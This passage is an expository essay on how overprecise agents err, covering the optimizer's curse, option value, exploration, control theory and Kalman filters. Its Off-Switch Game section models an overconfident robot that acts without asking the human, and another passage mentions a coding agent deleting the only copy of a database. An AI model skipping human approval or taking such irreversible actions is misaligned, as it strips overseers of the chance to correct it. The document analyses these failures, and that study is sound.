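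The bias doesn't depend on the errors following a bell curve. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best plan. Its average over many repetitions is therefore at least the best plan's true value. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions.

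Auctions produce the same effect with several agents, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions in which the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. It also cites a comparison in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what the agent would have expected before studying the plan. If V is the estimate, μ₀ the average value of such plans, τ² the variance of their true values and σ² the variance of the estimation error, the corrected estimate is

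$$\hat v=\alpha V+(1-\alpha)\mu_0,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

An agent that underestimates σ shrinks its estimates too little. Suppose it compares ten plans whose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and its estimates have errors with a variance of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.18 on average. The right α is 1/2, so the agent should expect the plan to be worth 1.09. But if it believes the standard deviation of its errors is 0.5 instead of 1, it uses a variance of 0.25, gets an α of 0.8 and expects 1.74. If it is offered a sure 1.4 instead, it refuses and loses 0.31 on average.

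| Plans compared | Highest estimate | What the agent expects | What it should expect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.84 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.67 | 2.29 | 1.38 |

A wider search finds better plans, but the agent's expectations rise faster than the plans improve. Its forecasts are right on average over all the plans, because it underrates the worst-looking ones as much as it overrates the best-looking ones. But it acts only on the best-looking plan, so overconfidence in its estimates makes it too optimistic about the plan it chooses. This happens even if utility is linear, because the mean value the agent should assign to a plan depends on the size of the estimation error.

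The curse comes from errors that differ between plans, and an agent searching a learned world model can encounter a very large number of them, which leads to model exploitation. Errors common to all the plans don't cause the curse. If a robot overestimates its battery by the same amount on every route, it still ranks the routes correctly, even though all its forecasts are wrong.

### Why unfamiliar plans win

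Shrinking doesn't change the order of the ten plans when the agent is equally uncertain about all of them, but it can when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One has an exact label that says 50. The labels on the other nine equal the number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and they say 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best, and four others also look better than the box with the exact label, but all nine contain only 45 coins.

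An agent's estimates are less reliable for novel plans than for familiar ones. Suppose it has five plans of each kind, and the true values in both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar plans and 2 for novel ones. On average, the highest estimate is 1.30 in the familiar group and 2.60 in the novel group, so the best-looking novel plan seems twice as good as the best-looking familiar one. Shrinking the estimates toward the mean by the correct amount lowers these averages to 1.04 for the familiar plan and 0.52 for the novel one, so the novel plan is actually worth half as much on average.

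An agent that shrinks its estimates, but believes all its errors are half their true size, expects 1.22 from the familiar plan and 1.30 from the novel one. It will choose a novel plan slightly more often than a familiar one, although it knows that its estimates for novel plans are four times as noisy. If it used the true size of its errors, it would expect more from the familiar plan.

*Decision System Engineering* describes the same pattern in selecting people. If an evaluator admits everyone whose raw score is above a high bar, too many come from the group with noisier scores, and those admitted from that group are worse. Shrinking noisy scores towards the mean reverses this. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* applies the point to charities, where donors are far less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of cash transfers.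 The less certain option isn't necessarily worse. If the true values of novel plans also vary more, the agent should trust high estimates of them more and shrink them less.

Shrinkage works only if the agent knows roughly what value to shrink its estimates toward, and ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal when it lacks this knowledge. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of employment. They built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method, which chose assignments with a predictive model and also evaluated them with a model, still produced estimated gains of about 60%. They also show that the model can be accurate and calibrated on past data and still produce false gains like these.

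A common safeguard is to choose an option using one half of the data and evaluate it using the other. This works if the errors are pure noise, but not if the models fitted to each half share a systematic bias. In one of the paper's examples, the bias comes from regularisation, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce. This shrinkage misleads the agent if zero is the wrong target for the options it favours. Of 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues examined, 53 relied on a model to evaluate their decisions.

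### Equal weighting and errors in the mean

An agent that divides its money equally among assets doesn't need to estimate anything, so it avoids all these selection effects. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 models of portfolio choice on seven datasets. None of the models, including those designed to reduce estimation error, consistently did better on new data. They calculated that, for data like the American stock market's, the basic optimiser would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of returns to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

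*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. It used the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation. The table shows monthly ratios for the basic optimiser, which chose its weights using the previous 120 months of data.

| Dataset | Optimiser, on the data it was fitted to | Optimiser, on new data | Equal weighting |
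|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| American industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Country indexes | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Market, size and value portfolios | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 20 size and value groups, plus market | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| The same, plus three factor portfolios | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

The optimiser did worse than its fitted result on every dataset and worse than equal weighting on four of the six, though it clearly beat equal weighting on the last. More strategies beat equal weighting on at least one dataset than in the original study, but none beat it on all six.

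Errors in the variances can't explain most of this. The industry dataset has 11 assets and 120 months of data, for which Pafka and Kondor's formula gives a factor of only 1.10, yet the ratio fell from 0.55 to 0.06. Errors in the means are probably the larger problem. In *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances on Optimal Portfolio Choice*, Chopra and Ziemba (1993) altered the optimiser's inputs for ten randomly selected stocks from the Dow Jones index and measured how much less the resulting portfolio was worth to the investor. Errors in means reduced its value over ten times as much as errors in variances, and over twenty times as much as errors in covariances.

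This is a serious objection to blaming bad portfolios on underestimated variance, but an agent's uncertainty about a mean is part of the variance it should plan with. In the example with ten plans, all the errors were in the means, and the agent went wrong because it underestimated how large those errors were.

The reply has limits, because errors in means lower an agent's expected payoff even when it knows how large they are. If the agent knew the true values of the ten plans, it could expect 1.54 from the best one. With noisy estimates and correct shrinkage, it can expect 1.09. A wider forecast can't recover that loss of 0.45, which comes from not knowing the true values. Only the further loss of 0.31, from refusing the sure 1.4, comes from overprecision. Chopra and Ziemba measured the total loss from errors in means, so we can't tell from their result how much of it an agent could avoid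 by admitting its uncertainty.

*Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) argues that admitting uncertainty can also justify holding fewer assets, because each additional asset brings more quantities to estimate. A concentrated portfolio is therefore not enough to show that its owner is overprecise.

Uncertainty about the mean also matters more the longer a plan runs. Chance gains and losses partly cancel over the years, but an error in the mean recurs every year. If an agent estimates the mean from T years of data and commits to an asset for H years, the variance from chance is Hs² and the variance from ignorance is H²s²/T. An agent that knows s but treats its estimate of the mean as exact therefore has

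$$k=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+H/T}}$$

For a standard deviation of 20% and 25 years of data, k is 0.98 over one year, 0.71 over 25 years and 0.5 over 75 years. The formula assumes that the agent can't revise its plan during those years. An agent that can revise its plan as results come in can correct some of its error about the mean before suffering the full loss from it.

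## Theory: why the agent commits before it has to

An agent can revise its plan only if its earlier steps allow it. A planner who builds a road through a forest can't bring the forest back. If the planner waits a year, it can still build the road, and it can use whatever it learns about the forest's value in the meantime. An agent that is too sure of its forecast expects new information to change nothing, so it sees little reason to wait.

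### What an open option is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution damage treated a matter of probability as if it were certain. The economist Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. Both analyses showed that irreversibility gives an agent a reason to hold back even if it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average payoff.

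Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let X be the payoff from developing a piece of land, compared with leaving it alone. An agent that waits until it knows X will develop only if X is positive, so on average it gets E[max(X, 0)]. An agent that decides beforehand gets the average of X or nothing, whichever is larger. The option value is the difference:

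$$E[\max(X,0)]-\max(E[X],0)$$

The option value of waiting is never negative. It disappears if the agent replaces X with its average, as Fisher admits he and generations of other cost–benefit analysts did. Waiting also has no option value if the agent can undo the act without losing anything or if no information will arrive. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as the three requirements for this kind of value.

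Suppose an irreversible act has a normally distributed payoff with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4. An agent that waits loses 0.7 but learns the payoff before deciding. If it acts now, it gets 1 on average. If it waits, it can avoid all the negative payoffs, which raises the average to 2.15, or 1.45 after subtracting the loss from the delay, so it should wait.

With k = 0.5, the agent believes the standard deviation is 2. It values waiting at only 0.70, so it acts now and gives up 0.45 on average. The spread matters even though the agent's utility is linear, because an agent that waits can still refuse the act once it knows the payoff. The error does no harm until k falls below about 0.71, where the agent switches from waiting to acting.

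### Why only bad news matters

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) turned the comparison into a rule. An investor should commit to an irreversible project only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake. In the example, 40% of payoffs are negative, with an average loss of 2.85. The product is about 1.15, which exceeds the 0.7 cost of delay, so the agent should wait. The agent with k = 0.5 underestimates both the probability and the size of a loss. It expects 31% of payoffs to be negative, with an average loss of 1.28, and commits because its product is only 0.40.

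Good outcomes don't enter the rule, because an agent that acts now gets them too. Suppose we change the example by replacing one in a hundred outcomes, all of them positive, with a windfall of 1,000. This raises the mean payoff by about 10, but the agent should still wait if waiting costs 0.7. *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”* interprets the investor's trade-off differently, but also finds that changes confined to sufficiently high profits may not change the threshold at which firms invest. So k can be misleading here, because an agent that underestimates only the upside will time the act correctly, while one with the right standard deviation may still act too early if it overlooks the worst outcomes.

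Bernanke also showed that certainty itself encourages commitment. In one of his models, an investor estimates the chance of a good outcome from the share of white marbles in an imaginary urn, adding a white marble after each good outcome and a black one after each bad outcome. When the urn holds more marbles, each new one changes the estimate less, and Bernanke proved that the investor commits more capital irreversibly. If the investor has ten marbles, six of them white, one bad outcome should lower the estimate from 60% to 55%. An investor with k = 0.5 acts as if it had 43 marbles and lowers the estimate only to 59%.

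Uncertainty gives a reason to wait only if it will be resolved soon. In another of Bernanke's examples, an energy cartel forms but might not last. Investors can build machines that either use a lot of energy or save it. Every machine earns something and idle resources earn nothing, yet even risk-neutral investors may build nothing for a while, because they can't convert one kind of machine into the other. An investor who is sure the cartel will collapse, or sure it will last, has no reason to wait.

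### How long to wait

Many investors can choose any moment to act, and their information arrives gradually. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved this problem for a project whose value V fluctuates like a share price, and the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the theory in a 1994 book. Let F be the fixed cost of the project, r the interest rate, and s the volatility, which is the yearly standard deviation of proportional changes in V. The payout rate d is the yearly return that the investor forgoes by not yet owning the project. If there is no time limit, the investor should act when V/F reaches

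$$\frac{\beta}{\beta-1},\qquad \beta=\frac12-\frac{r-d}{s^2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{r-d}{s^2}-\frac12\right)^2+\frac{2r}{s^2}}$$

With interest and payout rates of 4% and a volatility of 20%, β and the threshold are both 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If the investor believes the volatility is 10%, it calculates a β of 3.37 and invests when the project is worth 1.42 times its cost.

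To find what this costs, we need the value of the option under the wrong threshold. McDonald and Siegel show that if the investor acts when V/F reaches C, the option is worth

$$(C-1)F\left(\frac{V}{CF}\right)^{\beta}$$

where β comes from the true volatility. For a project that is now worth exactly its cost, a threshold of 2 gives an option worth 25% of the cost, and a threshold of 1.42 gives one worth 20.9%. The investor with k = 0.5 therefore loses about 17% of the option's value.

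| k | Believed volatility | Acts when value over cost reaches | Share of option value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 1.07 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 1.19 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.42 | 83% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.73 | 78% |

The investor gains nothing only if it ignores volatility altogether, because it then invests as soon as the project is worth its cost. McDonald and Siegel show that this familiar rule is generally wrong for projects that can be delayed. An investor with k = 0.5 still waits for a margin of 42%. Its gain is smaller than it should be, but it gets that gain sooner and is more likely to get it at all.

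Overprecision is therefore much less dangerous here than in choosing a stake, where k = 0.5 cost the agent eight times the best achievable gain. Here the agent chooses only when to pay a fixed price, and can't multiply its exposure by borrowing. Doubling the believed volatility even costs slightly more than halving it. But these figures are averages for an agent that cares only about money. If the irreversible step might destroy something the agent must not lose, as when a coding agent deletes the only copy of a database, the risk of ruin matters too.

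Some risks are a reason to invest sooner. McDonald and Siegel also consider a project whose value may suddenly drop to zero, for instance because a rival brings out a better product. This risk has the same effect on the threshold as a higher interest rate. If the chance of such a drop is 5% a year and the project's value otherwise has no trend, the threshold in the example falls from 2.0 to 1.6, so an investor that overlooks this risk waits too long.

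### When learning doesn't favour flexibility

In the land example, the agent either commits fully or keeps every option open. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, confirmed that in such all-or-nothing cases, the prospect of better information never makes the irreversible choice more attractive. When the agent can choose how far to commit, the effect of that prospect depends on the problem.

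Epstein's condition concerns the benefit of taking a slightly larger first step, assuming the agent later makes the best choice given its beliefs at that time. Better information makes the first step smaller if this benefit is a concave function of those later beliefs (one that curves downward), and larger if it is convex. If the function is neither, better information can make the first step smaller or larger, depending on what the agent might learn.

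As expected, the condition implies that a planner who converts farmland into highways should pave less now if it will learn more later. For saving, there are two opposing effects. A consumer who will soon learn the return on an investment has a reason to save more, because money saved keeps options open, but also a reason to spend more today, because better information improves the consumer's prospects. Epstein found that the prospect of earlier information reduces saving if relative risk aversion, A, is above 1, increases it if A is below 1, and has no effect if A = 1.

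Later authors disagree about how common the exceptions are. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that they are rare in practice. They point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so learning can favour flexibility even where the condition fails. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, are more doubtful because they find that the standard result depends on assuming that the decision cannot be reversed. If the agent can reverse it at a smoothly rising cost, the effect of learning may disappear or change direction. In their version of a forest example from Arrow and Fisher, the effect depends on how the curvature of the cost function changes, which few planners would know.

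Overprecision also differs from the change that Epstein's condition describes, which compares two agents that are equally uncertain today but will learn different amounts. An overprecise agent is too certain today, so it expects to learn too little. Epstein shows that reducing today's uncertainty and delaying information can have different effects. For example, a firm that must choose its capital and labour before learning anything about the price of its product needs only the average price, so k doesn't affect its choice. If the firm will learn the price before hiring, the spread generally matters, but a wider spread can raise or lower the best amount of capital. The land example is therefore good evidence about all-or-nothing acts, but it doesn't establish a general law about caution.

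Sometimes the agent can learn only by acting. *Endogenous Learning from Incremental Actions* (2019) studies a decision maker who expands a project in irreversible steps and learns faster the larger the project is. The paper finds that expanding now speeds up learning, but waiting lets the decision maker expand with better information. An overprecise agent undervalues both benefits, so it may expand too much or too little.

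### Why the agent doesn't ask

An agent can also get information before an irreversible act by asking someone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human decide. A rational human who knows the payoff allows the act only if the payoff is positive, so asking has the same benefit as waiting for the payoff to become known. If the robot believes the payoff has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4, asking is worth 1.15 more than acting at once. If it believes the standard deviation is 2, asking is worth only 0.40 more, and this advantage shrinks to zero as the believed standard deviation approaches zero.

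If asking is free and the human never errs, even a small advantage is enough to make the robot ask. But suppose the human gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, whatever the payoff. A robot with the right standard deviation values asking at 1.16 and acting at 1, so it asks. With k = 0.5, it values asking at only 0.86, so it acts without permission. A robot that is completely certain of the payoff will defer only if the human makes no mistakes.

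An agent can be right not to defer if its certainty is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When neither the human nor the assistant sees everything, giving the human more information can also make the assistant defer less. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which this happens even when both follow the best joint policy.

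### Why the agent doesn't explore

Now suppose the act has a mean payoff of −1 instead of 1, with the same standard deviation of 4, and a test costing 0.7 reveals the payoff. Without the test, the agent should refuse the act. With it, the agent can accept the act in the 40% of cases where the payoff is positive, which is worth 1.15 on average, or 0.45 after subtracting the cost of the test. An agent with k = 0.5 values the same information at only 0.40, less than the test costs, so it refuses the act without testing. It loses exactly as much as the agent that acted too soon, but because it is too timid. The test is now valuable because it can reveal a good outcome the agent would otherwise miss, so only the upper side of the distribution matters.

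In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) found the same pattern in a search among several options. Each option has a reservation price, the sure reward that would make the agent indifferent between accepting it and trying the option. The agent should try the options in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop once its best reward so far is above every remaining reservation price. A wider spread around the same mean generally raises the reservation price, since the agent can ignore a bad result and keep a good one.

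In Weitzman's example, a laboratory can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega saves 240 with a probability of 20%, and otherwise nothing. Omega costs more and takes longer to develop, but the laboratory should still try it first because its reservation price is about 58, compared with about 56 for alpha. If the laboratory underestimates omega's spread around its mean of 48 by half, it expects either 144 or 24, and omega's reservation price falls to about 20. It then tries alpha first and stops there whatever the result, so it never finds out whether omega works. In this example, the mistake lowers the average payoff only slightly, from 56.3 to 55.5.

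Weitzman assumes that the agent must inspect an option before taking it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2018) drops this assumption, so the agent can take an option uninspected, which saves the cost of inspection but risks the option being worse than expected. An overprecise agent can then make both mistakes in a single search, by taking its favourite option and rejecting the others without inspecting any of them.

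Exploring is worth more when choices repeat, because the agent can use a discovery many times. Suppose a delivery robot knows one route and expects another to be worse by 1 unit a day, with a standard deviation of 4. One day's trial would reveal the second route's true average. The trial loses 1 unit on average, but being able to switch afterwards gains an average of 1.15 units on each later day, so the trial is worthwhile if the robot has at least one more day of deliveries. With k = 0.5, the robot thinks it needs three later days to justify the trial. With k = 0.25 it thinks it needs about 12, with k = 0.125 about 236, and with k = 0 it never tries the second route.

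One trial may not be enough if results are noisy. Suppose the second route is better by 1 on average, but daily results have a standard deviation of 4. The route then has a 40% chance of looking worse on its first day. A robot that takes this one result as the truth goes back to the old route for good, losing an average of 1 unit a day. If the first day had made a bad route look good, the robot would have kept using it and soon discovered the mistake. Overprecision therefore tends to correct itself when an option looks good and the agent can reverse its choice, but it can last indefinitely when an option looks bad, because the agent stops collecting the evidence that would change its mind.

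## Control theory: feedback strength, safety margins and filters that stop listening

A thermostat doesn't need a good weather forecast, because it can measure the room again in a minute and correct any error. This feedback protects an agent from many of its own mistakes. In the standard model of control theory, an agent can underestimate the variance by any factor and still choose the best action.

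### When the variance drops out

Let x be a system's distance from its target, u the agent's correction, and w a random shock with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. From one step to the next,

$$x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t+w_t$$

where a is the share of a deviation that persists and b is the strength of the correction. At each step the agent pays x² + u², and it wants the lowest average cost in the long run. The best rule is u = −Kx, with a fixed feedback strength K. If a = 1.1 and b = 1, deviations grow by 10% a step when nobody acts, and the best K is about 0.70, whether s is 1 or 100.

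One step ahead, the average squared deviation is (ax + bu)² + s². The correction affects only the first term, so s² remains whatever the agent does. An agent with k = 0.5 expects only a quarter of the average squared deviation it will actually get, but no other rule would have made that average smaller.

QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* credits this result to Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957). Theil showed that, under certain conditions, a planner who maximises expected utility takes the same first action as one who replaces every uncertain quantity with its mean. Economists relied on it for decades. According to *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), policy models generally included only additive shocks, so in them a central bank's uncertainty about future shocks did not affect the interest rate it should choose.

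This is a stronger counterexample than the agent that maximises average profit, because squared costs penalise large deviations heavily. Even with these costs, the spread affects the agent's choice only if its actions change the spread. A thermostat that heats more only shifts the temperature, whereas an investor who stakes more also widens the spread of results.

The result also assumes that the agent can make corrections of any size. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (2014) examines controllers with limits on their actions. It shows that ignoring uncertainty is still optimal for one-step plans, but for longer plans it establishes this only in part of the state space. If a heater may soon reach full power, there is a reason to start it early, and how strong that reason is depends on how large the next shock might be. An agent that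 plans for bad cases instead of the average also has to know the variance.

### When the agent doesn't know how strongly its action works

Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, considered a policymaker who doesn't know how strongly the economy will respond. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by one percentage point, and a rate rise of size u lowers it by bu, where b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. The average squared miss is

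$$(1-u)^2+\sigma^2u^2$$

which is smallest when u = 1/(1 + σ²). The second term grows with u because a larger rate rise multiplies the uncertainty about b.

If σ = 1, the bank should choose a strength of 0.5, which is half the rise that would close the gap on average. Its expected loss is then 0.50. With k = 0.5, the bank believes that σ is 0.5 and chooses a strength of 0.8. It expects a loss of 0.20, but its true expected loss is 0.68. A bank that ignores the uncertainty chooses a strength of 1 and has an expected loss of 1.00, the same as if it had done nothing.

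The Banque de France illustrates Brainard's rule with a comparison Jerome Powell made as chair of the US Federal Reserve, that someone unsure how strong a medicine is should start with a somewhat smaller dose. The Bank of England's *Monetary policy and uncertainty* notes that academic studies nevertheless often assume policymakers act as if they were certain.

Overestimating the uncertainty does just as much harm in this example. A bank with k = 2 chooses a strength of 0.2 and also loses 0.68. Underestimating the spread did far more harm to an investor than overestimating it, because the investor could borrow without limit. The bank never has a reason to choose a strength above 1, so its error is bounded. But if the true σ is 2, the right strength is 0.2, and a bank with k = 0.5 chooses 0.5 and loses 1.25, which is more than it would have lost by leaving the rate alone.

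### When caution means acting more strongly

Uncertainty about a, the persistence of a deviation, has the opposite effect. Suppose a varies from step to step with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, while b is known to be 1. A deviation of size x then adds a standard deviation of 0.8x to the next step, so correcting harder now reduces the later spread. The best K rises from 0.70 to 0.93. An agent with k = 0.5 chooses 0.75, which is too weak and makes its long-run cost about 16% higher than necessary.

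*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces this reversal to a 1979 analysis by the economist Roger Craine. Söderström (2002), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters*, found it in a dynamic model. There, a central bank unsure how long inflation will persist may respond more aggressively to reduce its uncertainty about future inflation. Uncertainty about the model's other parameters weakened the response. Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024), in *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, reached a similar conclusion for the euro area, where great uncertainty about wages, profits and prices called for raising interest rates earlier.

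Overprecision therefore makes a controller too forceful when its actions add spread, and too weak when they remove it. Most real systems have both kinds of uncertainty, so knowing that k is below 1 isn't enough to predict the direction of the error.

### When no feedback is good enough

Repeated action can turn Brainard's bounded loss into an unbounded one. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, showed that if a and b are too uncertain, a planner with an infinite horizon has no optimal rule at all. Ku, Athans and Varaiya (1977), in *The Effects of Discounted Cost on the Uncertainty Threshold Principle*, give the formula. If a and b vary independently around their means ā and b̄, the threshold parameter is

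$$m=\sigma_a^2+\bar a^2-\frac{\bar a^2\,\bar b^2}{\bar b^2+\sigma_b^2}$$

The quantity m is the smallest factor by which any linear feedback rule can multiply the average squared deviation at each step, before new shocks are added. If m is 1 or more, the agent can't keep the average squared deviation under control. The formula for m doesn't include additive shocks.

*Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs* (2018) reproduces the original numerical example, in which ā is 1.1 and b̄ is 1. If only b is uncertain, the threshold is a standard deviation of about 2.18. In the simulations, the cost grew without limit once the variance was too large.

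An overprecise agent can lose control even below the threshold. Suppose a is exactly 1.1 and b has a standard deviation of 2. With the right K, 0.22, the average squared deviation shrinks by 3% a step. An agent with k = 0.5 chooses a K of 0.48 and expects the average squared deviation to shrink by 38% a step, but the average grows by 29%.

A short test may not reveal this. Without new shocks, the deviation in any single run still shrinks to zero with probability one, and the average grows only because of increasingly rare runs in which b is repeatedly far from its mean. The gambler who stakes everything on each bet also owes his high average to rare runs, but in his case they are winning runs.

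Discounting the future can hide the problem further. Ku and colleagues show that if the agent multiplies costs by a factor α for each step of delay, an optimal plan exists as long as m is below 1/α. With α = 0.9, the limit is about 1.11. For any m between 1 and that limit, the optimal plan lets the average squared deviation grow forever, but slowly enough for discounting to outweigh the growth. An optimal plan can therefore be unstable, so Ku and colleagues recommend checking stability separately.

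### Safety margins

Quadratic costs penalize a miss to the left as much as an equal miss to the right. A drone flying beside a wall has a limit on only one side, so it should plan a path some distance from the wall. If its position is normally distributed around the path with a standard deviation of 8 cm, a path 18.6 cm from the wall gives a 1% chance of touching it. With k = 0.5, the drone estimates the standard deviation as 4 cm and leaves only 9.3 cm.

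In general, a planner that keeps z believed standard deviations from a limit is really only kz true standard deviations away. The chance of crossing the limit is

$$P(\text{violation})=\Phi(-kz)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Planned chance of violation | Margin, in believed standard deviations | Actual chance at k = 0.9 | Actual chance at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 12% | 26% |
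| 1% | 2.33 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.27% | 6.1% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 9 in a million | 0.87% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 34 in a billion | 0.14% |

The strictest safety guarantees are wrong by the largest factor. At k = 0.5, a planned 10% chance of touching the wall less than triples, but a planned one-in-a-million chance increases almost 9,000 times. If the drone passes the wall 100 times a day with the one-in-a-million margin, the planned rate is one touch in 27 years, but the actual rate is about six a week.

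A stricter margin still makes the drone safer. The problem is relying on the stated probability, for example by deciding that the drone is safe enough not to need a bumper.

The table assumes a normal distribution, which has thin tails. If positions follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, the chance of violation at a margin of 4.75 believed standard deviations is 0.19% even if k = 1, and 1.3% if k = 0.5. Halving the believed standard deviation therefore makes violations seven times as common, while wrongly assuming a normal distribution makes them 1,900 times as common as planned, even when the standard deviation is correct. For very strict margins, a correct standard deviation offers little protection unless the agent also knows something about the tail.

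### Optimal controllers with no margin for error

A controller also needs a margin for errors in its model. One such margin is how much stronger or weaker the actuators can be than the model assumes before the system becomes unstable. For a linear system with quadratic costs in continuous time, the optimal controller has a guaranteed margin if it measures the state exactly. The system stays stable as long as the actuators have more than half their assumed strength, however strong they are.

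Most controllers have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, typically with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that forecasts the state and then moves the forecast part of the way towards each new measurement. The controller then acts as if the filter's estimate were the truth. If the model is right, this combination is optimal, by another certainty equivalence result. But Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that it has no guaranteed safety margins.

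Doyle proved this with an unstable system with only two state variables. When the weights and noise levels all equal 1, the optimal controller loses stability if the actuators are about 6% stronger or 8% weaker than assumed. Other weights and noise levels can make the margin arbitrarily small. The controller is designed with the correct noise variances, but the design treats actuator strength as known, so k = 0 for that quantity.

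Doyle suggested designing the filter with fictitious noise, as if random disturbances entered the system through the actuators. He and the engineer Gunter Stein published the method in 1979. The added noise widens the filter's forecast, so the filter relies more on measurements and less on the assumed effect of the controls. Engineers call the method loop transfer recovery because it recovers the margins of a controller that measures the state exactly. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Loop Transfer Recovery* presents it as an alternative to the direct design, which may work well if the designer really knows the noise.

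Where the designer adds the noise is crucial, as these figures for Doyle's system show.

| Noise assumed in designing the filter | Weakest actuators tolerated, relative to the model | Strongest tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the controller measures the state exactly | 0.47 | No limit |
| Doyle's original disturbance, variance 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Doyle's original disturbance, variance 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 |
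| Disturbance at the actuators, variance 1 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Disturbance at the actuators, variance 10⁶ | 0.52 | 6.05 |
| Disturbance at the actuators, variance 10¹² | 0.47 | 167 |

In the third row, the designer has assumed an enormous variance and made the controller more fragile. Doyle remarked that engineers had often treated larger assumed disturbances as an informal way to make a controller less sensitive. Inflating the variance helps only if it widens the forecast in the directions where the model may be wrong. It also makes the filter rely more on measurements, so more of their noise reaches the controls.

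*Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (2020) applies a similar idea to the model's coefficients. The designer treats the fixed coefficients a and b as if they fluctuated at every step. A rule that keeps the average squared deviation under control in this imagined system also stabilises the real one, and the added noise pushes the design away from rules that barely work.

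### Filters that ignore new data

A Kalman filter can also be overprecise about the state itself. If the forecast has error variance P and the measurement has error variance R, the filter should move the forecast a share P/(P + R) of the way towards the measurement, the same formula that shrinks the estimated value of a plan. Suppose both variances are 1. The filter should then move halfway, which leaves an error variance of 0.50. With k = 0.5 for the forecast, the filter uses a P of 0.25 and moves only 20% of the way, which leaves an error variance of 0.68. These losses are the same as in the interest-rate example because in both cases the agent divides its weight between two options and misjudges one of them.

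The error can grow with time. Suppose a filter tracks an object using a model that treats it as stationary, and the measurements have a standard deviation of 1. The filter's estimate is the average of all the measurements so far, so the hundredth measurement moves it only 1% of the way. If the object is actually drifting by 0.1 a step, the estimate is about 5 units behind after 100 steps, though its calculated standard error is only 0.1. After 1,000 steps it is 50 units behind, with a calculated standard error of 0.03. The measurements show the drift, but the filter gives each new one almost no weight. Engineers call this filter divergence.

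A little fictitious noise prevents this. If the designer assumes that the object also moves at random with a variance of 0.01 a step, the weight on each new measurement settles at 9.5%, and the estimate never falls more than about one unit behind on average. The assumption is wrong, since the object moves steadily, but it keeps the filter from underestimating its error variance too severely.

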